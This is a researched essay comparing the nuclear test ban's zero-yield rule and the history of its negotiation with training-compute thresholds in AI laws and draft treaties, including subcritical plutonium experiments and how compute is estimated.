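# The zero-yield nuclear test ban, AI training-compute limits, and the development that continues beneath them

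## What a nuclear test ban and a training-compute limit each forbid

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), open for signature since 1996, bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its size or purpose. It does not ban nuclear weapons or research on them, so a state that keeps to the treaty may still squeeze plutonium with explosives to see how the metal behaves, simulate a detonation on a supercomputer, and redesign the parts of a warhead.

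A training-compute limit for artificial intelligence resembles a nuclear test ban in that it applies to one large step and leaves much of the surrounding work unrestricted. Developers train AI models by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and the limit attaches a legal consequence to any training run that uses more than a stated number of operations. Existing laws use such numbers to decide which developers must take extra precautions. Several draft treaties would go further and ban the largest runs.

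### Chain reactions below and above the line

When a neutron strikes a nucleus of plutonium-239 or uranium-235, the nucleus can split, or fission, releasing energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of those neutrons escape through the surface of the metal, some are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, and some cause further fissions. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation to the number in the generation before.

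Below *k* = 1 the material is subcritical and any chain reaction in it dies out. With *k* = 0.9, one starting neutron leads on average to 0.9 neutrons in the next generation, 0.81 in the one after, and so on. Including the first neutron, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With *k* = 0.99 the total is 100. So a subcritical assembly multiplies neutrons and releases some nuclear energy, but it needs a supply of neutrons from outside to keep going.

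At exactly *k* = 1, each generation of neutrons produces another of the same size, which is how a power reactor runs at steady output. Above 1, the material is supercritical and the reaction grows. At *k* = 1.1, the number of neutrons rises by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, in 100 generations. A generation in a weapon lasts roughly ten billionths of a second, so this takes about a microsecond. At *k* = 0.9, 100,000 neutrons would fall to about three over 100 generations.

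A supercritical reaction can still release very little energy. The 100 generations at *k* = 1.1, starting from one neutron, release only a few millionths of a joule, against 4.2 billion joules for a tonne of TNT. If the reaction continued uninterrupted, it would release as much energy as a tonne of TNT after some 470 generations, within five microseconds. An experimenter who stops it early can therefore achieve a supercritical reaction with almost no yield (the nuclear energy released, which specialists state as a mass of TNT).

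The primary is the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon. Chemical explosives compress its plutonium until it becomes supercritical, and the energy from fission sets off a larger second stage. Boosting means putting a gas of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen, inside the primary. The gas fuses and releases a burst of neutrons that split far more of the plutonium.

Full nuclear tests showed whether all of this worked together in a real device. Weapon designers wanted them to develop new designs, check the safety and reliability of existing warheads, and study the effects of explosions. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) reports that President Carter came close to a comprehensive ban in the late 1970s but pulled back after hearing that the United States needed further tests to keep old weapons reliable and to develop new ones. It lists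 1,030 tests by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union, 210 by France, and 45 each by Britain and China.

### What Article I forbids, and where the treaty stands

Earlier treaties only restricted testing. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 barred its parties from nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The CTBT contains no such figure. Under Article I, reprinted in *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each party agrees not to carry out nuclear weapon tests or "any other nuclear explosion". It must also prevent explosions anywhere under its control and may not encourage or take part in anyone else's. The words "any other" extend the ban to peaceful explosions, such as those for excavation, which could otherwise serve as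 cover for weapon tests.

The test ban treaty does not define "nuclear explosion". According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers all take it to mean any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction.

Much nuclear work remains lawful on that reading. *Article I*, an official US government commentary, sets out the US understanding that the treaty prohibits nuclear explosions, not every activity that releases nuclear energy. Its examples of permitted work include computer modelling, laser fusion experiments, and experiments that use explosives on fissile material while keeping it subcritical. It also lists the design, development and production of nuclear weapons, and "changes to weapons", as permitted provided no nuclear explosion takes place. Even preparations for a nuclear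 test are allowed. During the negotiations, delegations rejected a proposal to ban them because they considered a ban unnecessary, hard to define and costly to verify.

This fits poorly with the purpose given by the treaty's own organisation, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), the Vienna body that runs the monitoring system. Its *Text of the Treaty* describes the aim as stopping the development of new nuclear weapons and preventing upgrades to existing ones. The treaty pursues that aim only indirectly, by banning the test explosions that designers used, and whether development stops depends on how much they needed those tests.

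The treaty is also not in force. It will take effect 180 days after all 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. Russia, also a signatory, ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed. Nearly all other states support the treaty. The Arms Control Association counted 188 signatures in October 2026, and the CTBTO announced in *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) that Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July.

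For now, the nuclear powers refrain from testing largely because of moratoria that each could end. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. President Trump also accused Russia and China of having already tested, which both countries deny (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). The CTBTO's sensors can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT and above (Floyd, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2026), so the treaty's zero-yield limit is far below what can be detected remotely.

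### Training compute and why regulators measure it

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them in response to data. One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 53,000 A100s one week. In practice it would take longer, because chips rarely reach their rated speed.

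An outsider who knows the size of the model and of its dataset can also estimate the total without seeing the chips. A widely used rule of thumb is

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*,

where a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of one. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how each parameter should change. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for any one token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

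Most of that computation went into pre-training, the general first stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Afterwards, in post-training, developers fine-tune the model on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which makes successful answers more likely by rewarding them.

Whether post-training should count towards a legal threshold is disputed. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training. They found that fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent to the compute, and that downstream developers repeat it so often that measuring it again each time would be impractical. Yet they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, which is a good reason to monitor them. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts pre-training, fine-tuning and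 the generation of synthetic data together. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission that Heim co-wrote a year later, came closer to that view. It recommended counting by default all computation that contributes directly to updating the deployed model's parameters, and warned that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened as developers relied more on other stages.

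Regulators chose to limit compute largely because the alternatives are worse. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its training compute rises, a relationship known as a scaling law, and models with lower error are generally more capable. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can check it without reading the code. Because more compute costs more, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Limiting dangerous abilities directly would fit the purpose better, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

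Compute is still a rough proxy for what a model can do. Error falls smoothly with scale, but particular skills may not improve smoothly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, reports that the early models in the GPT-3 series could do almost no arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when their scores jumped. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Whether they are right may not matter much to a regulator, since a sum or a cyberattack either works or it doesn't. Better methods also let developers reach a given ability with less compute over time. Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds to act as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination, and they want the results of that examination to determine what the developer must do.

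### Which thresholds ban and which only trigger duties

The laws so far mostly follow that advice, but the proposed treaties do not, because they are meant to stop some systems from being built. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight international proposals, four of which name a compute threshold. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The other three are 2025 plans by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre.

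| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | Status | What a larger run triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | In force | Presumption of systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | In force | Transparency and incident reports. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework |
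| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ | Revoked in 2025 | Notice to the government, with safety-test results and security measures |
| MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues | 10²² | Proposal | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| MIRI draft, post-training | 10²³ | Proposal | Ban |
| MIRI draft, any training run | 10²⁴ | Proposal | Ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | Proposal | Ban |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ / 10²⁷ | Proposal | Licence / ban |
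| Aguirre | 10²⁵ / 10²⁷ | Proposal | Licence / ban |

Neither of the two laws in force forbids a training run of any size. A developer who passes 10²⁵ FLOP in Europe or 10²⁶ in California takes on legal duties but may continue training. The thresholds in the proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand because it is uncertain where danger begins. A model undergoes no physical change at 10²⁴ or 10²⁷ FLOP comparable to the one at *k* = 1, where a nuclear chain reaction becomes self-sustaining. The MIRI paper cites the 150-kiloton limit of 1974, also a figure that negotiators chose, as a precedent for a numerical cap.

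Scher and colleagues deliberately set their limit low, at 10²⁴ FLOP. They wanted it to be below the level at which they expected models trained with 2025 methods to be dangerous, with a margin for better methods later. DeepSeek-V3 and between 50 and 100 other models had already exceeded that limit by mid-2025.

The separate limit for post-training applies to existing models. Many are free to download, and no treaty could recall them. The draft therefore treats any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training and bans it above 10²³ FLOP, which would stop large modifications while still letting people use the models they have.

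Between 10²² FLOP and the bans, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10²² FLOP, it could train without telling anyone. The largest cluster that the draft would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility is sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. That cluster would take around a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

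Scher and colleagues do not expect these limits to remain effective on their own. They argue that AI capability comes from both computing power and better algorithms, so limiting only one would let progress continue through the other. Their draft therefore restricts research as well. Neither the CTBT nor the AI laws in force restrict research in this way. The practical question for both a weapons laboratory under the test ban and an AI developer under a compute limit is how much they can still improve through work that stays within the limits.

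## How zero yield became the rule, and where the line runs

When talks on a comprehensive test ban opened in Geneva in January 1994, none of the five recognised nuclear powers was ready to give up every kind of nuclear explosion. By the summer of 1996, all five had accepted a ban on nuclear explosions of any yield, however small. Technical advice and a political crisis in mid-1995 both contributed to the change. The five powers did not write this zero-yield rule into the treaty.

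### What the five powers wanted to exempt

The talks took place in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum for negotiating arms control treaties. While its delegates drafted articles on monitoring and administration, the five met privately to decide which "activities not prohibited" to keep. According to Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history of the negotiations, the United States wanted to exempt tests with yields up to 1.8 kg of TNT, Britain up to about 45 kg, Russia up to 10 tonnes, and France up to somewhere between 100 and 300 tonnes. The top of the French range was more than 160,000 times the American figure. China stayed out of this bargaining. It proposed a ban on any nuclear weapon test that releases nuclear energy, but wanted to keep the right to set off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Other delegations understood that China would want a high threshold,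 perhaps 500 tonnes, if the other four agreed on one.

The five never discussed these numbers openly in the conference, so the figures come from leaks. Johnson reported from Geneva for a group of British organisations and had earlier campaigned for a test ban with Greenpeace, so she was not a neutral observer. But *The Role of Hydronuclear Tests and Other Low-Yield Nuclear Explosions* (1995) gives nearly the same figures. Cochran and Paine, two analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a US environmental group, published it during the talks.

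The American figure came from a safety rule. Every warhead contains chemical explosive, which a bullet or a fall might set off at a single point. US officials call a weapon "one-point safe" if such an accident has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing more than 1.8 kg (four pounds) of nuclear yield. They regarded 1.8 kg as a reasonable margin of error around zero and denied that it was a threshold. In 1993 the Clinton administration had considered a treaty permitting tests up to a kiloton and decided against it, so it believed it had already chosen a comprehensive ban.

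The other nuclear powers disliked the American figure. According to *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, which Johnson's Acronym Institute published in 1996, the final year of talks, they believed that US technology could extract considerable design information from tests as small as 1.8 kg. France had not yet perfected its computer simulations, and China thought it was less able to use data from very small tests to improve its simulations. Each therefore had reason to insist either on a much larger exemption or on none for anyone.

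Specialists call tests at the bottom of this range hydronuclear, because the metal core flows like a fluid under the pressure of the explosive. The chain reaction becomes self-sustaining for a moment and stops when the metal expands. Both superpowers had used such tests. The Los Alamos laboratory ran an extensive series of them during the US moratorium on nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961, and Cochran and Paine found that at least one was apparently used to develop a low-yield tactical warhead. Russian sources told them of numerous Soviet experiments with yields under 100 kg, but not when they took place. Weapons development had therefore already continued during a halt to testing, and the non-nuclear states had reason to ask what a small exemption would be for.

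Cochran and Paine set out what tests of each size would offer.

| State | Exemption sought in 1994 | What tests of that size would allow, according to Cochran and Paine |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg | Safety tests and some measurements of how plutonium behaves |
| Britain | About 45 kg | Much the same work, with clearer data, more room for error and fewer tests |
| Russia | 10 tonnes | Significant help to a new nuclear state that wants lighter fission weapons, and the first real value for weapons development in an established one |
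| France | 100 to 300 tonnes | Study of fusion, and a partial check on new boosted designs |

How much a state learns from a test also depends on its testing experience. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* reprints a table from a 2002 US National Academy of Sciences study that compares what more and less experienced states could achieve at different yields. With tests below a tenth of a tonne, a less experienced state could run safety tests, with difficulty, while an experienced one could also validate a simple fission weapon that yields around 10 tonnes. With tests between 10 tonnes and one or two kilotons, a less experienced state could make its first-generation weapons somewhat lighter and more efficient, while an experienced one could partly develop the primaries of new thermonuclear weapons. A single yield limit would therefore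 have favoured the states that had tested most.

### How the exemptions collapsed in 1995

Britain and France had initially also wanted the treaty to permit an occasional nuclear explosion "in exceptional circumstances" to check the safety of their weapons. France suggested one every five or ten years. No other state supported them. Nobody could verify that a state was not using such a test to improve a design. India and Pakistan replied, in effect, that a government that doubts the safety of a weapon should get rid of it. Britain and France dropped the request on 6 April 1995. The United States had already dropped its own proposal to let parties leave the treaty easily ten years after it took effect.

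The timing mattered because members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were to meet in New York in April and May 1995 to decide whether to extend it beyond its first 25 years. The non-nuclear states had more leverage before that meeting than after it. In 1994 many of them were willing to tolerate hydronuclear tests if that secured a test ban in time. That summer the chair of the talks, the Mexican ambassador Miguel Marín Bosch, tried to speed them up with a complete draft, but France, Britain and China objected so strongly that he never presented it. China was still testing, and France wanted to put off decisions until after its presidential election. Johnson argues that the nuclear powers lost whatever chance they had of a treaty with a low threshold because of the delay.

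On 11 May 1995 the New York conference extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. As part of the bargain, the nuclear powers promised a test ban no later than 1996 and "utmost restraint" until then. Four days later China exploded a device of about 100 kilotons. On 13 June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced that France would end its moratorium and carry out up to eight tests in the Pacific. Many of the states that had given up their leverage by agreeing to the extension felt cheated.

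In Washington, meanwhile, the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff were pressing for a ceiling of 500 tonnes. Some officials who backed it had earlier asked for a kiloton, so they presented 500 tonnes as a compromise. Robert Bell, who handled arms control at the National Security Council, also hoped it would end the quarrel among the five. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the weapons laboratories, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed it. On 18 June the defence secretary, William Perry, publicly confirmed that the administration was considering yields from zero to several hundred tonnes. When the Geneva conference debated the treaty's scope on 27 June, it became clear that the non-nuclear states would no longer accept any threshold.

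Cochran and Paine had made the technical case against an exemption that April. They accepted that hydronuclear tests could in principle help a laboratory check an ageing warhead, but argued that technicians could find any deterioration serious enough to show up in such a test by taking the warhead apart and X-raying it. They weighed this slight benefit against two risks. Preparations for a hydronuclear test look much like preparations for a bigger one, so a treaty that allowed hydronuclear tests would need elaborate rules for monitoring active test sites. A state could also use permitted tests, together with simulation, to build up a stock of new designs ready for full testing on the day it decided to leave the treaty.

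Cochran and Paine acknowledged limits to their case. A country that wants a first, simple bomb does not need hydronuclear tests, so banning them would not stop it. A ban on explosions this small also could not be enforced with remote sensors. The two expected enforcement to rely on national intelligence and on insiders who report violations, and they wanted the treaty to protect those insiders. Both sides used the difficulty of detection in their arguments. In 1994, supporters of an exemption cited it as a reason not to ban very small tests. By 1995, their opponents were arguing that legal small tests would make every suspicious event at a test site harder to judge.

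The study with the most influence in Washington came from JASON, a group of senior scientists who advise the US government. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had asked them what tests of various sizes would add to confidence in the American stockpile. In *Nuclear Testing*, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) began with the evidence from more than 1,000 US tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous 20 years. They concluded that the warheads the United States planned to keep were safe and reliable, and then considered possible limits on test yield one by one.

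The scientists saw little use in hydronuclear tests. To hold the yield below four pounds, experimenters have to alter the primary so drastically that the result is a poor guide to small changes in the real weapon. At best, such tests could reconfirm one-point safety, which the US arsenal did not need. Tests of up to 100 tonnes would show part of the fission process before boosting begins, which the scientists called a partial and possibly misleading indicator of performance. Boosting brings a modern primary to its full yield, so these tests would leave out the step that designers most need to check.

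The answer changed at 500 tonnes, because a test of that size can reach the start of boosting. If a laboratory rebuilt an ageing primary with new parts, a 500-tonne test could give it some confidence that the rebuilt version would reach full yield. Drell and colleagues accepted this argument but pointed out that ageing problems would appear over decades, and that the laboratory would have to test the rebuilt weapons themselves. A few years of 500-tonne tests before a final ban would improve theory and computer codes, but they could not show that a warhead built twenty years later would work. The tests would help only if they continued indefinitely, which would make the comprehensive ban a threshold treaty.

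If a whole weapon type developed a fault so serious that only a nuclear test could certify the repair, the scientists thought the test might need a yield above 10 kilotons. The United States would then have to withdraw from the treaty even if the treaty allowed tests of up to 500 tonnes. The scientists therefore gave low-yield testing a lower priority than better surveillance of the stockpile and larger performance margins, meaning a bigger gap between the yield a primary is sure to produce and the yield the weapon needs. They still wanted the treaty to permit subcritical experiments.

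The study assumed that the United States would not develop new weapon designs, so its finding that small tests have limited value applies to a country maintaining an arsenal it has already tested thoroughly. But assessments by Cochran and Paine and by the National Academy of Sciences suggest that tests of tens or hundreds of tonnes would help a government that wants new designs, which was a good reason to ban such tests.

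O'Leary's department released the findings on 4 August, during a Senate debate on testing. By then protest against the French tests had spread beyond governments, and consumers in Australia, Germany, Japan and elsewhere were boycotting French goods. In the United States, 137 members of Congress, 24 of them senators, had signed letters calling for a total ban. On 10 August France told the Geneva conference that it now envisaged a "truly comprehensive prohibition". The next day President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban".

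French diplomats later claimed credit for the breakthrough, while Johnson, who was on the campaigners' side, gives more of it to them. The Acronym Institute's account from the time points to the bargaining itself. China would not accept four pounds as zero, and the other powers found four pounds too small to be useful. That left a true zero or a much higher ceiling, and nobody could agree how high. The five did not have to haggle over zero, and the JASON findings allowed Clinton to choose it without appearing to neglect the stockpile.

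Clinton attached six conditions to his decision, including a well-funded programme to maintain warheads without testing, which helped to win over the weapons laboratories, and a continuing ability to resume tests. He also said he was prepared to leave the treaty if officials could no longer certify a warhead type critical to deterrence. Britain adopted zero yield in September 1995 on similar terms. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, endorsed it beside Clinton at a summit in April 1996. Russia's ambassador confirmed it in Geneva on 14 May, listing conditions much like the American ones.

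China announced on 28 March 1996 that it accepted a ban on weapon tests "without any threshold", but it kept demanding an exception for peaceful explosions until June. Almost every other state opposed this, and Canada helped China find a compromise. The treaty bans peaceful explosions, but Article VIII lets any party ask a review conference to consider allowing them. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and the parties would then have to amend the treaty, again by consensus.

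### The proposals that would have gone further

The zero-yield rule banned nuclear explosions of any size, but several states had wanted to forbid more than explosions because they feared that the leading nuclear powers would keep developing weapons by other means. Marín Bosch complained in early 1995 that technologically advanced countries tend to ban a weapon or an activity for everyone once they no longer need it. India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, pointed out that the 1963 treaty had driven testing underground and added, "we do not wish the CTBT to drive testing into the laboratories".

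Indonesia made the most radical proposal. It argued in 1994 that the treaty should cover simulation on supercomputers, and in June 1995 it tabled a text that would ban all nuclear weapon testing, explosive or not. Australia's draft, which became Article I, prohibits any nuclear weapon test *explosion*. Without the word "explosion", the ban could have covered laboratory work and computer models too. Indonesia accepted the Australian wording in February 1996, on the stated understanding that it would ban "all types of nuclear tests", but the nuclear powers did not read it that way. Iran put the broader wording into a complete draft treaty later that month, but no other state took it up.

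India defined the forbidden act by its physics. It borrowed from a text by Cochran and Paine, who had proposed banning explosions and any other release of nuclear energy caused by deliberately compressing fissile or fusion material with chemical explosives. They had included an allowance of "X grams" in brackets, in case negotiators preferred a tiny limit to zero. India removed the allowance and extended the ban to compression "by chemical explosive or other means".

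The changes made the text easy to attack. "Other means" could include the lasers that scientists use to compress fusion fuel, and India itself wanted to develop laser fusion. India had also written "any nuclear weapon explosion" where other drafts had "test explosion", and the nuclear powers objected that this would outlaw the use of nuclear weapons in war. Another clause made each state responsible for places beyond its control. India later inserted "rapid" before "assembly or compression" to spare civilian research, but this did not convince the critics. Western delegations ignored India's invitation to help improve the text. They preferred to combine Australia's simpler wording with an understanding that it meant zero yield.

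Germany and Sweden sponsored the proposal to ban preparations for a test. The Swedish ambassador, Lars Norberg, conceded that such a ban would be difficult to define and verify but thought the treaty should at least cover direct preparations for an explosion. The ban would have allowed inspectors to step in before a test, whereas the monitoring system can only detect one afterwards. Four of the nuclear powers and, to general surprise, Australia lobbied against the proposal. Germany and Sweden had withdrawn it by April 1996.

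Iran pursued the same end by asking for the verified closure of all nuclear test sites, and Algeria, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Ukraine endorsed the idea. The United States refused on behalf of the five nuclear-weapon states, saying the sites were also research laboratories, and the supporters never proposed treaty text. France dismantled its Pacific sites after a last test in January 1996. The United States, Russia and China still do weapons-related work at theirs, and most of today's suspicions concern what happens there.

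In November 1995 the US Department of Energy announced that it would begin a series of subcritical experiments with plutonium in Nevada the following summer. Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised the plan in Geneva, and the non-aligned states pressed harder to include in the treaty a statement that it was meant to stop weapons from improving. India wanted to describe this in the preamble as the "principal objective". Britain refused, but was willing to describe it as a result of the ban. Pakistan asked for a separate article on the treaty's purposes, to hold the United States to its assurance that a test ban would put several new kinds of weapon out of reach.

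The final preamble stayed close to the British position. It recognises that ending nuclear explosions will help disarmament "by constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons", which describes the constraint as a result of the ban.

### What counts as an explosion

Britain announced its support for Australia's wording in April 1995, when it was still defending a right to small tests. The United States and France had also backed that wording before they adopted zero yield. The wording was therefore compatible with an exemption of 1.8 kg or 45 kg, as long as governments did not count such small events as explosions. In August 1995 the governments changed their interpretation of the wording but not the wording itself, so anyone who wants to know where the line runs has to read their statements about it.

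The United States had opposed a definition from the start. In *Transparency for nuclear weapons test sites*, von Hippel (2020) quotes the State Department, which told Congress in 1997 that a definition was unnecessary and "probably would be problematic". The department also said that all the negotiating parties understood, after Clinton's announcement, that the United States would continue some activities that may release nuclear energy.

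In the US view, a test breaks the ban if it produces "a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". The name "zero yield" is therefore a little misleading, because the criterion is whether the chain reaction sustains itself, not how much energy it releases. Von Hippel describes planned US experiments in which a burst of neutrons would start fissions in subcritical plutonium and release about 0.3 joules, which is roughly 25 million times less than the old 1.8 kg exemption but not zero. The US interpretation allows these experiments because they stay subcritical, but prohibits a hydronuclear test even if it yields only a few grams.

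Whether Russia and China accepted exactly this line is disputed. Kimball (2019), in *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing*, argues that they did. Stephen Ledogar, who led the US delegation in Geneva, told the Senate under oath in 1999 that Russia and the other nuclear powers had agreed to ban hydronuclear experiments. On whether Russia had agreed, his answer was "a categorical 'yes'". Russian officials took the same position in 2000, when they asked parliament to ratify the treaty. In 2017 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, wrote with the head of the CTBTO that the treaty prohibits nuclear explosions "whatever the yield". For China, Kimball cites Ambassador Sha Zukang's statement in March 1996 that the ban would have no threshold.

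Most doubts about this have come from American critics of the treaty. In 2009 the Republican appointees to a congressional commission on nuclear strategy wrote that the parties had no agreed definition and that Russia read the treaty differently. The full commission, split over ratification, agreed that there seemed to be "some ambiguity and confusion". In 2019 Robert Ashley, head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said Russia had never affirmed the phrase "zero yield". The State Department insisted in 2011 that all parties shared the American understanding, but admitted in 2019 that US efforts "did not produce a documented agreement" among the nuclear powers on what a nuclear explosion is.

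Ashley's point about the phrase is weak. Several governments prefer to say "no threshold" or "regardless of the power", and the State Department has treated these as equivalent. But a promise to ban explosions of every size leaves open what counts as an explosion. In May 1996 Russia's ambassador, Grigori Berdennikov, told the conference that Russia had always opposed thresholds, although it had earlier tried to protect tests of up to 10 tonnes. General statements about thresholds are therefore weaker evidence than statements that mention hydronuclear tests.

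Good evidence of Russia's position comes from Ledogar's testimony, the parliamentary record of 2000, and Berdennikov's 2005 statement that the treaty allows explosive experiments only if they are "purely chemical". The evidence for China is more indirect. China originally proposed to ban weapon tests that release any nuclear energy, but dropped those words in 1996, saying that the parties had reached a common understanding. It would be odd if that understanding permitted more than China's own draft had. On balance, the record supports the view that all five meant to ban hydronuclear tests, but it cannot settle a legal argument as a signed definition would.

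Some of the statements are stricter than the American definition. Britain said in September 1995 that the treaty should permit no test explosion involving "any release of nuclear energy, no matter how small". Taken literally, both that wording and Berdennikov's "purely chemical" are hard to reconcile with an experiment that deliberately starts fissions. Von Hippel doubts that the negotiators ever discussed such subcritical experiments and places them between what is clearly allowed and what is clearly forbidden. He adds that the United States will use equipment costing more than a billion dollars to learn what Russia or China could find out much more cheaply from hydronuclear tests. Drawing the line at a self-sustaining reaction therefore favors the country that can afford the best instruments.

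States disagree about what the ban means, and the United States has also accused Russia and China of cheating. In June 2019 the Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia had conducted tests with a nuclear yield. It published no evidence, and Russia's foreign minister called the charge "a crude provocation". According to Rusten's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (2026), the US official Thomas DiNanno accused China in February 2026 of conducting a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and hiding it by decoupling, which weakens the seismic signal. China called this "outright lies". The CTBTO's sensors had recorded two very small tremors that day, 12 seconds apart, but the organisation said it could not determine their cause from the data alone. An on-site inspection might establish the cause, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force.

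## Subcritical and hydrodynamic experiments

Under a ban on self-sustaining chain reactions, weapons scientists can still study implosions with real explosives in two ways. In a hydrodynamic test, they build a mock-up of the primary and replace its plutonium with another heavy metal, usually one that cannot sustain a chain reaction. In a subcritical experiment, they use plutonium, but in an amount and arrangement that keep it below criticality. Neither fully replaces a nuclear test. Scientists can use a mock-up to check the implosion's shape and timing, but not how plutonium behaves in it. Experiments with plutonium must differ enough from the weapon to stay subcritical.

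Plutonium is hard to imitate because it passes through six crystal forms between room temperature and its melting point, and their densities differ by up to a quarter. *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), an article for the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, quotes the physicist Chris Frankle, who calls subcritical experiments "our only source of ground truth on explosively driven plutonium".

### What the experiments measure

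The explosive destroys the object within microseconds, so the instruments have to record everything as it happens. To follow the surface, experimenters shine laser light on it through optical fibres. A surface moving towards the fibre raises the frequency of the light it reflects. When this light mixes with the original beam, the brightness pulses at a frequency

*f* = 2*v*/*λ*,

where *v* is the speed of the surface and *λ* the wavelength. With infrared light of 1.55 millionths of a metre, a speed of one kilometre per second produces about 1.3 billion pulses per second. Fibres aimed at many points show whether the metal is moving evenly.

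The condition of the surface matters as well as its speed. A shock wave reaching a metal's surface can throw off a spray of fine particles. In a real primary, these particles could mix with the fusion gas and weaken boosting, so the laboratories want to know how much spray different samples produce.

X-rays show the interior. The fraction that passes through the metal is e^(−*κρx*), where *ρ* is the density, *x* the thickness and *κ* a measure of how strongly the material absorbs. Compressed metal therefore casts a darker shadow, from which scientists can work out the metal's density and symmetry. A single image shows only one moment from one side, so the main US machine for hydrodynamic tests, the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrodynamic Test facility at Los Alamos, has two accelerators at right angles, one of which takes several images in quick succession.

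These measurements help to show whether ageing changes how plutonium implodes. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so only 0.14 percent of it decays in 50 years. But each decay leaves a helium atom in the metal and drives a uranium nucleus through it, knocking thousands of other atoms out of place. Over decades this damage could change the metal's strength or density. If old and new plutonium move, spray and compress alike when driven by the same explosive, ageing has probably not changed the implosion much.

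The same comparison works for remanufactured parts. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made the plutonium cores of American warheads until 1989. Los Alamos now makes them by a different process, and no core made that way has been used in a nuclear test.

The experiments also serve weapon design. Russ Olson, who directs the Nevada weapons experiments for Los Alamos, told Gibson that his programme is "evaluating new concepts" and answering new questions about design. The Department of Energy's budget request, the *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, lists uses for its subcritical testing equipment that include designing the nuclear explosive package, the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear yield. The laboratories feed the results of all these experiments into the computer codes that predict how a whole weapon would perform.

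### The laboratory under the Nevada desert

The United States began its subcritical series in July 1997, a year later than announced. It runs the experiments nearly 300 metres below the Nevada test site, in the Principal Underground Laboratory for Subcritical Experimentation (PULSE). An undated fact sheet from the NNSS, the organisation that runs the site, describes PULSE as the only place in the country where scientists can conduct such experiments with weapons-relevant quantities of plutonium.

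The laboratory grew out of preparations for nuclear explosions. According to Gibson, workers drilled two shafts there in 1968 for a test that the government cancelled. Twenty years later they added a tunnel for another test, Ledoux, which took place in 1990. After the 1992 moratorium, Ron Cosimi, a Los Alamos engineer, suggested using the site for a new kind of experiment. The laboratory now has almost two miles of tunnels.

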